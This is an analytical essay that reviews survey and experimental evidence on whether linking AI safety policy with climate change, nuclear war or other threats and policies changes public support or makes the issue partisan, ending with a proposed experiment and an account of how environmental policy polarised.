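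| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Pause on environmental rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Only the social justice measures and the pause on environmental rules had a statistically significant effect on overall support. A fall of 0.08 would result if about a quarter of respondents moved one step down the scale, for example from slightly supporting a policy to slightly opposing it. A fall of 0.05 would result if about 15% did.

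The pause would have stopped new regulations from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Combining it with the climate policies halved the partisan gap, mainly because liberals' support fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Conservatives' support rose only from 0.44 to 0.46, which could easily be chance. The average of the two groups fell from 0.575 to 0.525, and this package was the least popular of all, although a campaigner who cared only about reducing polarisation would have chosen it. Even people who called themselves somewhat conservative gave the climate policies less support when the pause came with them.

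The social justice measures had the opposite pattern. They included a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, and a rule reserving at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by members of those groups. Conservatives' support dropped, and liberals' support did not rise significantly. The evidence that these measures widened the gap is weaker than the evidence that they lowered support. The gap grew from 0.27 to 0.35, but a change that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

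In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist who worked on the study, attributed the losses to "negativity bias", people's tendency to react more strongly to what they dislike than to what they like. His explanation matches the last column of the invented table of three voters, but the experiment does not prove it, because Marshall and colleagues did not ask respondents about the added measures separately. Conservatives may have wanted the pause but disliked the climate policies more, or they may not have cared much about the pause.

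### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. In the later study, support fell because of measures on race and gender and a pause on environmental rules, which are very different from a job guarantee or affordable housing. Matthew Burgess, another member of the team, said that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative. If so, redistribution should attract more people than a social justice measure or a cut in regulation.

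The real conflict is over redistribution, which clearly raised support in the 2020 study but not in the 2024 one, though even here the studies tested different policies. Marshall and colleagues combined climate policy with higher taxes on households earning more than $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or unionised clean-energy jobs. Only the unionised jobs closely match an economic measure that had done well before, and government health insurance had already lowered Republican support in the 2020 study. Retraining for fossil-fuel workers also compensates people who might lose their jobs because of the climate policy, while health insurance is much less connected to those losses.

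Part of the difference may also be chance. The margin of error for redistribution in the later study ran from about −0.04 to +0.04. If 12% of respondents had moved from slightly opposing a policy to slightly supporting it, the average would have risen by a third of 0.12, or 0.04. The later study could therefore have missed a gain about as large as the earlier one. UC Santa Barbara notes that the new data showed a similar pattern, but the differences were too small to be significant. But Marshall and colleagues got similar results when they recoded each answer as simply for or against, so a lack of precision is probably not the whole explanation.

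The two designs also test slightly different things. A conjoint experiment is good at showing which measures increase support for a package. Judging by Bergquist's slides, a proposal with no economic measure could still include a social programme and a carbon tax, so it was not always a climate policy by itself. Marshall and colleagues compared one policy with the same policy plus one addition, which is closer to the choice facing the sponsors of a single-issue bill.

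Marshall and colleagues left out party cues so that people would react to the content. The earlier conjoint experiment may have included them. Bergquist's slides describe what appears to be the same experiment, with proposals sponsored sometimes by Democrats and sometimes by both parties. Proposals were more popular when both parties backed them, especially with Republicans. But neither study exposed people to a months-long campaign against the package, which a real bill would probably face.

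### Later experiments on the choice of ingredients

Adding a popular measure may do little to raise support for an unpopular one. In *Economic and behavioural policy coupling has divergent effects on electric vehicle adoption*, a survey across four countries, a high carbon tax lowered predicted support from 57% to 25% among liberals and from 65% to 18% among conservatives. Adding a mandatory climate label, which people liked, brought support back up to only 33% among liberals and 26% among conservatives, recovering a quarter of the loss in the first group and about a sixth in the second.

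A tax had a similar effect in research on food policy. *Examining public support for comprehensive policy packages to tackle unhealthy food environments* reports average support of 65.4% for the packages it tested. The most popular, supported by 81.1% of respondents, combined better teaching about nutrition, encouragement to drink water, and mandatory standards for food in schools and public institutions. The least popular, supported by 43.0%, combined a tax on sugary drinks with mandatory standards in public institutions. Both packages included mandatory standards, so people probably objected to the tax.

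Yet when the same respondents could choose a single measure instead, they rejected the package in favour of one of its parts in 46.6% of the tasks, and about a third of respondents did so nearly every time. They resisted packages less when they could design one themselves. A poll can therefore find a large majority for a package even though many of its supporters would prefer only one part of it. Sponsors deciding whether to combine measures need to ask about the parts as well.

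Redistribution may give voters a reason to support climate reforms, rather than being something they merely tolerate. *Climate change mitigation and workers' interests* found that people became more supportive of ambitious climate reforms after reading messages about economic security or about moving resources from the wealthy to less prosperous regions. The experiment changed how the reforms were presented, so it cannot show how much support the economic measures themselves would add, but it suggests that sponsors can gain support by drawing attention to them.

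### The Green New Deal after people had heard of it

Early support for a policy package can disappear quickly, as it did for the Green New Deal, the most famous climate package. Two Democrats, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, introduced the resolution in Congress in February 2019. It called for a ten-year shift to clean energy, millions of well-paid jobs, stronger union rights and funding for higher education.

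In December 2018, before the Green New Deal resolution appeared, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described the plan to registered voters without mentioning its sponsors' party. MPR News' *Survey* (2018) reports that 82% had heard nothing about it, and that 93% of liberal Democrats and 57% of conservative Republicans supported it. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reports that by April 2019 most voters had heard of the plan and Republican support had fallen sharply. Republicans who had heard the most were the least likely to support it, while Democrats still liked it. According to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*, support among those who watched Fox News more than once a week fell from 54% to 22%.

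These surveys do not show why Republicans changed their minds. They may have learned who proposed the plan or found out about parts of it they disliked. People who already opposed such policies may also have been more likely to watch Fox News, although Gustafson and colleagues still found the relationship after controlling for alternative explanations.

In an experiment reported in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, McConnell (2022) tested the effect of a policy's name separately from its content. McConnell surveyed 1,203 residents of the rural western United States in early 2021. Everyone read about a policy to cut greenhouse gases, build infrastructure and create millions of jobs, and for some, the question also called it "the Green New Deal". The name alone lowered support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Republicans' average fell from 3.2 to 2.4, and support also fell among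 people who identified with neither party. The change among Democrats was small and could have been due to chance.

McConnell converts the overall drop to 9.1 percentage points by dividing it by seven, so the figure does not mean that 9.1% of people switched sides. The sample was unusual, because only about 1% of the people contacted responded and the region has relatively few Democrats. But random assignment makes it unlikely that different kinds of people read each version, and the versions described the policy identically. Telling one group about local droughts, wildfires and heat waves before naming the plan did not significantly reduce the name's negative effect.

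Republican politicians often attacked the Green New Deal as too expensive. Benegal and Green (2022), in *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal*, tested whether such arguments work by showing 2,008 Americans different prices for six climate policies. The price made little difference for most policies. One exception was a fund to help communities cope with disasters, which 52% supported when they saw no price and about 41% supported at the higher prices. People tended to prefer policies that their own party endorsed. But each policy always carried the same party's endorsement, so some of that preference may have been for the policies themselves.

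Early polls on a package that includes AI could therefore be misleading even if they describe every policy accurately. They would measure support for a list of policies, but by the time of the vote people might be reacting to a slogan and the politicians who use it.

### How packages fare in Congress

Legislators may combine policies for reasons that have little to do with public opinion. Marshall and colleagues note that a package can win over particular members by giving each something they want. This matters because one vote can decide whether a bill passes. Such deals are closer to the trades between governments than to persuading the public.

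The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, for example, combined large subsidies for clean energy with lower prices for prescription drugs and a minimum tax on large corporations. Marshall and colleagues explain that its provisions for oil and gas producers helped win over moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin. The Senate was evenly divided, so the bill needed every Democratic senator and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

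The package became law, but bundling did not protect all its parts from later cuts. In July 2025, without any Democratic votes, Republicans passed a tax and spending law that ended the tax credits for buying electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. Tax credits for nuclear power largely survived, as did the government's new authority to negotiate drug prices.

This history does not prove that combining the policies made them partisan. Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about climate policy, and a bill on clean energy alone might have divided them just as much or failed to pass. Smaller climate measures have also passed Congress with support from both parties as part of larger packages. The coronavirus relief bill of December 2020 included research subsidies for solar and wind power, and the infrastructure bill of 2021 included money for renewable energy. Adding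 infrastructure did not make climate policy more popular in the experiment, but members of both parties could still vote for climate measures in a bill they want for its roads and bridges.

By contrast, a bipartisan 2019 bill that combined a carbon tax with a pause on EPA rules failed in committee. The same kind of pause later lost support in the experiment. The failure of one bill is weak confirmation of that result, since most bills fail in committee and a carbon tax has strong opponents of its own.

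### An AI testing bill with a climate chapter

None of these experiments concerns AI, and they combine policies rather than threats. Someone who rates a carbon tax and a minimum wage together has to judge two policies, each with its own costs, while someone who hears a speech that mentions AI and climate change together is not being asked to accept an emissions limit. The results are therefore relevant to a policy package that includes AI, but not to grouping threats together.

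The effects might also differ in size for AI. Americans have argued about climate policy for decades, and many already know which side they are on. If they have thought less about AI testing, they might infer more from a climate chapter about what kind of bill it is, and more of them might change their minds.

The next table shows how a package could affect an AI testing bill in a country with two equally large parties. All the percentages are hypothetical.

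| Proposal | Party A | Party B | All voters | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing bill alone | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |
| With emission limits for data centres | 77% | 33% | 55% | 44 points |
| With faster permits for data centres | 62% | 48% | 55% | 14 points |

Party A's voters already like the testing bill, so adding emission limits raises their support by only 2 points. Among Party B's voters, it lowers support by 12 points. Total support falls from 60% to 55%, and the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 44. To make up for the loss in Party B, the limits would have had to raise support in Party A from 75% to 87%.

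Faster permits produce the same total of 55% but a much smaller gap. They attract a few voters in Party B and drive away many more in Party A, much as the pause on environmental rules drove away liberals. This version might suit sponsors who need a few votes from Party B, as long as Party A's legislators do not abandon the bill. Either package could also be worth the loss of public support if it won over a committee chair who would otherwise block the tests.

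Before drafting the bill, sponsors could check these effects by asking one random group of voters about the tests alone and a different group about each package. They could then have every group read the attacks they expect from opponents, and ask again.

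## Whether concern about one threat displaces concern about another

A speech that merely names AI beside nuclear war and climate change could also weaken support for AI rules if people have a limited amount of concern to share among threats. Psychologists use the term *finite pool of worry* for the idea that people worry less about other threats when they become more worried about one. Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

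Threats may compete for concern, for media and legislative time, and for money and staff. Time has a firmer limit than concern, because a newspaper has one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings in a session. Money and staff depend on budgets, and a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to both an AI group and a disarmament campaign. The three can also change independently. In a year when newspapers hardly mention AI, voters may worry about it as much as ever and a foundation may keep funding AI research. Surveys can measure concern, but researchers have to count articles, hearings and grants to measure the other two.

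### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 was an unusually good opportunity to test the hypothesis, because it suddenly gave people a large new worry unrelated to climate policy, and several surveys had already covered climate change.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and analysed about 124 million British tweets. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) used a larger British panel, surveyed in November 2019 and June 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined links that people in the United States shared on Facebook.

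| Measure | Source | Change as COVID-19 spread |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of climate change, four questions | Evensen and colleagues | No significant change on three, a fall of 0.10 on a five-point scale on the other |
| Priority for the environment over the economy, from 0 to 10 | Beiser-McGrath | Down 0.255 |
| People naming climate or the environment as the most important issue | Beiser-McGrath | Down 0.8 percentage points |
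| Share of British tweets containing "climate" | Evensen and colleagues | From 0.145% to 0.064% |
| Share of American Facebook links about climate change | Spisak and colleagues | From 0.25% to 0.05% |

People talked about climate change far less but considered it almost as serious as before. After three months of lockdown, 55% of respondents to Evensen and colleagues' survey thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite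 pool of worry is limited.

Beiser-McGrath nevertheless concluded that the pandemic reduced climate concern. Both British panels answered their later surveys in June 2020, so the questions probably explain the different results. Respondents can name only one issue as the most important, so those who choose COVID-19 can't choose climate change, even if they fear it as much as before. The question about the environment and the economy also requires a choice between the two. Beiser-McGrath found an especially large shift among people who had felt secure before the pandemic and then began to worry about paying their bills, which suggests that the cause was fear for their income rather than a limited capacity for worry.

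For AI policy, the small drop in priority may matter more than the steady level of worry, because salience depends on how an issue ranks against others. A survey of nearly 8,000 people in five European Union countries by Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, found that they were still worried about climate change in 2024, despite the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Yet Bruegel also reports that climate had fallen to fourth place among priorities in Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey.

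Some evidence does support the original hypothesis. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But different people may tweet about the climate at different times, so calmer tweets do not show that any particular person had stopped worrying.

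Concern about AI may be easier to displace than concern about climate change was. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, since beliefs tend to settle as a subject becomes familiar. Fewer people have had decades to form a view of AI risk. But mentioning another threat in a speech is a much weaker distraction than a pandemic that closes schools and offices.

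### Reminding people of a second crisis

An experiment on fuel taxes comes closer to testing the effect of such a sentence. *Short-term priorities can 'crowd out' support for climate policies* (King's College London, 2024) describes an April 2022 survey of 21,000 people in 17 European countries by Julian Limberg, Philipp Genschel and Laura Seelkopf. About 28% of those who read no reminder of any crisis supported taxes on fossil fuels, compared with about 40% of those who first read a reminder of climate change. When the reminder also mentioned COVID-19 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine, support was only about 30%. Telling people that the damage from climate change was uncertain and might be far in the future lowered support much less, to around 37%.

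The additional crisis therefore wiped out most of the reminder's benefit but did not push support below its starting point. If AI works the same way, a campaigner who lists several threats may lose most of a message's benefit without turning anyone against AI rules. The climate reminder also worked about twice as well in countries where few people had named the environment as a pressing issue. Since AI ranks low among most people's priorities, a message about it could raise support a lot, and mentioning other threats could undo much of that gain.

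However, the researchers wrote the additional sentences to represent a trade-off between crises, whereas the 2023 statement on AI called for action on AI alongside other risks. King's College London advises policymakers to link climate change to events that seem more immediate. The experiment did not test that advice, but its results give some reason to doubt it. The effect of linking threats may depend largely on whether the audience sees them as parts of the same problem or as separate problems.

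*War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures* (Rinscheid and Koos, 2023) found no distraction. In the same month as the fuel-tax experiment, the study asked 5,438 Germans to imagine the coming autumn. Some pictured a worse war in Ukraine with sharply higher prices, some a dangerous new COVID-19 variant with new restrictions, some both crises, and some neither. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, their willingness to pay more or give up personal freedoms to limit climate change.

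The war scenario made no significant difference. The COVID-19 scenario raised willingness to pay by 0.13 points and willingness to give up freedoms by 0.15. With both crises together, the increases were 0.13 and 0.22. These effects are small, but the finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts decreases.

The wording of the questions may explain why the two experiments disagree. Rinscheid and Koos mentioned climate change in the question itself, which reminded respondents of it. The other survey asked about "fuel taxes", and respondents thinking about Ukraine might have thought only of the price of petrol. If this explanation is right, grouping threats would do less damage to an AI proposal whose purpose is obvious, such as a law to stop AI systems helping people make biological weapons. A rule about registering large computing clusters would suffer more, because voters might not connect it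 with any danger unless reminded.

### Headlines about catastrophe and present harm

The largest experiments on AI test whether concern about one AI risk displaces concern about another. Critics of the 2023 statement argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

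Participants in three groups read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's *capability* of causing various outcomes, the *likelihood* of those outcomes within ten years, and the *impact* they would have. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed these ratings compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

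| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
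| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible without making present harms seem less so. In February they also raised people's estimate of AI's ability to cause present harms. The only sign of displacement came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, just short of statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. The published figures imply that the June effect was between about −0.2 and +0.4, allowing for sampling error, so a true drop of 0.42 is unlikely.

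Participants also consistently rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and considered present harms more likely. Headlines about extinction did not change this ranking.

These results weaken the claim that extinction warnings crowd out concern about bias or misinformation. They apply less directly to lists of global threats, because people reading about nuclear war may stop thinking about AI altogether, while those reading about a rogue AI system are still reading about AI. The experiments also measured reactions immediately after people read a few headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other societal issues and support for AI governance, but their main analysis covers only capability, likelihood and impact.

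### Agendas and budgets

Many critics who call talk of AI existential risk a distraction are objecting to its effects on investment, companies and politicians, not on ordinary people's worries. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their complaint from articles and interviews. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

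Concern about extinction could delay legislation on algorithmic bias even if no voter became less worried about bias. Suppose a government has time for one AI bill this year. After a month of headlines about extinction, it chooses a bill on testing the most capable models and postpones one on discrimination in hiring. A survey like the one by Hoes and Gilardi would find that people cared about discrimination as much as before, so it would not detect the delay.

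Swoboda and colleagues doubt parts of the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. More money could also support work on present and future problems at once, and technology executives were only some of the people who signed the 2023 statement. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose campaigning gives the team some stake in the dispute.

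The same distinction matters when AI shares a list with nuclear war or climate change. Of the three scarce things, public attention has the clearest record of displacement, since climate links on Facebook fell by 80%. But Spisak and colleagues found that sharing briefly recovered during the record wildfires of autumn 2020, most strongly in the western states. Legislators may behave differently from Facebook users, because a committee can keep working on a bill that has disappeared from the news. The Paris AI summit suggests that a wider agenda can make it easier to drop a safety promise, but France and the United States also had other reasons to neglect that promise.

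Displacement is hardest to judge for money because a new subject can bring its own funding. FAS's work on AI had outside funding, for example, so it may have taken little from the budget for nuclear policy. But the staff who organised workshops on AI could not spend the same hours on missiles. An organisation that adds AI to its work can therefore avoid some displacement by raising new money, but it also has to hire people rather than give existing staff more tasks.

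### Jobs, weapons and extinction

If people's attention is more limited than their capacity for worry, campaigners have to choose carefully what to say in the short time they get. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

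They used best-worst scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages each time. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. This method avoids a common problem with ordinary ratings, in which many people call everything "very important".

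Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often rejected messages about inequality and mental health, although the low score on mental health was largely due to one unpopular message about an AI therapist. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

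The ranking shows which AI messages people prefer, but not how many people each message would persuade. Suppose 70% of voters would sign a petition after reading about jobs, and 60% after reading about extinction. Extinction could finish last in every comparison and still persuade a majority. Jobs could also finish first even if no message persuaded anyone to sign. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

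The weapons theme is the most relevant to linking because it connects AI with another danger. Its score suggests that describing a concrete way for AI to cause mass deaths may be more persuasive than a general warning of extinction. But the messages differed in both the danger they described and the connection they made, and none of the six themes was climate change. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people could imagine nuclear war in the 1980s because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima or lived through the bombing of other cities. A comparison with nuclear war might therefore make AI risk easier to imagine, but it might also make the risk seem unreal next to a weapon that has already destroyed two cities.

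All four researchers work for organisations that campaign, advise campaigns or try to influence policy. They start from the view that the public must demand action on AI, and they recommend a strategy based on jobs and children. This is a reason to treat their result with caution, although they also take extinction seriously and had no obvious wish to see it come last. Their explanation for the result is weaker than the result itself. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers they cannot relate to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect reactions to AI.

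The test also predates the surge in public attention to AI in September 2026. That month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern, especially among Democrats. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

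The 73% figure is compatible with existential risk's last place in the message test, because the poll asked people whether they were concerned, while the test asked them to choose between concerns. A person can be afraid of extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, also observed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, which agrees with the message test, where weapons scored above extinction. However, none of these polls repeated the test, so the gap between the themes may have changed.

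Greater concern had not made AI a leading election issue either. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported the day before the November vote that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Some worries were growing together. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. If people had a strictly fixed amount of worry, a rise in these concerns would require a fall in others, and no poll has identified which ones fell.

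### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

The 2023 statement grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted their explanations into themes, and an answer could fit more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
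|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |

The 36% who mentioned other priorities amount to about 11% of everyone surveyed. Younger people who disagreed gave this reason more often than older ones (43% to 28%). Many objected to the comparison, including one who wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement had not mentioned, so people still compared AI with a threat that was left off the list.

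These answers could mean that the comparison provoked a backlash, or that people rejected the ranking but would have supported action on AI anyway. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more dangerous can still want AI companies to test their models. Rethink Priorities raised both possibilities and could not decide between them. Its researchers did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed with the statement, so the survey does not count anyone the comparison may have won over. People are also not always good at explaining their own opinions, and someone who dislikes the statement for another reason may mention nuclear war only because the statement mentions it.

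Many respondents assumed that governments can wait if AI is not dangerous today. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparation has to begin early, which does not require convincing anyone that disaster is close. A speaker could do this without naming any other threat, or could use one as an example, such as by pointing out that a country cannot build up a stockpile of masks after a pandemic has started.

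### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly paired AI with climate change or nuclear war and then measured support for AI policy. The fuel-tax experiment varied the threats but did not include AI. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI but did not pair it with another threat. The experiments on policy packages combined policies rather than threats.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give everyone the same short description of an AI testing law and vary only the text before it. One group would read about the dangers of AI alone. Other groups would read the same text with an added sentence of equal length about nuclear war, climate change, or something harmless. The harmless sentence is necessary because any extra text might distract people. A control group would read nothing beforehand. Everyone would then say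 whether they supported the law and where AI ranked among the country's problems, so the researchers could detect a message that raised support for the law but lowered the priority people gave AI.

Two more groups could test whether describing the threats as similar has a different effect from describing one as a cause of the other. One group would read that AI, like nuclear weapons, could kill millions of people. The other would read that AI in a missile-warning system could help start a nuclear war. If only the second message raised support, campaigners would have a reason to explain how the threats are connected instead of listing them.

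Such an experiment would need many participants because the effects may be small. Suppose 60% of people support the law after reading about AI alone, and 56% support it after reading a comparison with nuclear war. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 2,400 people in each group, or 12,000 across the five main groups, which is only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited in total. With 400 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a fall of ten percentage points but would probably miss a fall of four, and might wrongly report that the comparison did not reduce support.

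The researchers should also contact participants again after a week or two. A comparison with nuclear war might help people remember the AI risk, or they might remember only the nuclear war. The experiment would still measure only voters' reactions. To find out whether grouping threats leads to fewer hearings on AI or less funding for it, researchers would have to follow committees and grantmakers over several years.

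## Whether linkage makes AI safety a partisan issue

Comparing AI with another threat might not change anyone's opinion of an AI law at first, but the law could still lose support a year later if the comparison leads voters to associate it with one party. Many of the objections to linking AI with climate change come from this fear. Whether it is justified depends on how issues come to divide the parties.

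### Do voters follow their leaders or lead them?

Suppose a legislature takes up the AI testing law before either party has a position on it. Voters have no party cue, so they judge the law by its description. Then a sponsor ties the law to a problem or remedy already associated with one party, perhaps by arguing that tests would catch software that discriminates by race, or by proposing a large new federal agency to run them. Legislators have argued about race and the size of government for years, so they now know roughly where they stand on the law. Party leaders and interest groups endorse or attack it, and voters adopt the position of the leaders they trust. The process can stop at any of these points. For instance, if the leaders of both parties endorse the law, voters who follow them won't divide along party lines.

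There is good evidence that voters adopt the policy positions of politicians they already support. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz compared repeated interviews with the same people and found that their policy views rarely led them to change their vote. As he explains in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, they usually chose a candidate for some other reason, such as the economy, and then adopted that candidate's positions. In a 2012 poll, 74% of people who wanted abortion to be legal in all cases approved of President Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who wanted it never to be legal. The two issues are unrelated, and the pattern was absent among people who did not know the parties' positions on abortion.

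New Zealand provided an unusually clean test of whether voters adopt their party's positions, because few people there choose a party based on its view of the flag. In 2015 the prime minister, John Key, campaigned for a new national flag, and the opposition leader, Andrew Little, campaigned against it. A long-running survey included a question about the flag in 2013, before either campaign, and again in 2016. Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions* reports that voters had moved towards their own party's side.

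Agadjanian (2020), in *Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do*, found that party leaders influence their supporters' opinions on policy, while members of Congress and other prominent figures have little effect. Leaders may be able to do this without giving reasons. EGAP, a network of researchers who run political experiments, describes one in which voters received letters from a politician. A letter that only stated the politician's position made people significantly more likely to support a policy they had opposed. The researchers found no evidence that a letter with a long justification had this effect.

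In the rival account, the change starts with voters. People who care about AI might leave a party that opposes the testing law, or politicians might notice what their supporters want and adjust. The distinction matters because the same partisan gap can occur at very different levels of support, as in this invented example with two equally large parties.

| Situation | Party A | Party B | All voters |
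|---|---|---|---|
| Before the parties take sides | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Party B's voters follow their leaders against the law | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Voters change party because of the law | 75% | 45% | 60% |

A 30-point gap between the parties in support for the law can open in two ways. If Party B's voters follow their leaders, the law loses half its supporters in that party and its national majority. If voters change party instead, 15% of each party's members swap places and nobody changes their mind about AI.

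Most of the evidence suggests that people change their views to fit their party more often than they change party to fit their views. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky studied Americans whose party and self-described ideology came into line between 1994 and 1996. Three-quarters had changed whether they described themselves as liberal or conservative, 9% had changed party and 16% had changed both. Even people who switch parties seem to adopt their new party's views afterwards. *Adapting to party lines* found that Dutch and Swedish voters who moved to the radical right became stricter on immigration over time, while those who moved to the Greens became less strict. However, these studies concern general ideology and immigration, and people might be more willing to leave their party over an AI law they believed could save their lives.

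### How environmental policy divided the parties

American environmental policy went from broad agreement to deep division. Jeffrey Heninger studied the change for AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI. His *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* reports that in 1990 more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next two decades, Democratic support stayed roughly constant while Republican support fell sharply. Gallup, which asked similar questions, found that the partisan gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

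This looks more like voters adopting their party's view than switching parties to match their own. If environmentalists had simply moved to the Democrats and their opponents to the Republicans, support for environmental spending should have risen among Democrats as it fell among Republicans. The evidence is not conclusive, because Americans also became less supportive of government spending in general in the early 1990s, which could have hidden a rise among Democrats.

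Voting records in Congress are better evidence that politicians moved first. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, used the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. The influence of party on these scores had grown since the late 1970s. Yet in Heninger's account, Republican and Democratic voters moved closer together during the 1980s. Karol also compared senators from states that had elected one from each party. If politicians were only reflecting their states' opinions, the two should vote alike, but they diverged about as much as the Senate as a whole. Voters could still have had some influence, since each senator has to please a different set of supporters to win a primary.

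Heninger argues that alliances made environmentalism partisan. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his thesis, climate scientists and environmentalists courted Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. This neglect and several badly designed proposals gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with the Republicans.

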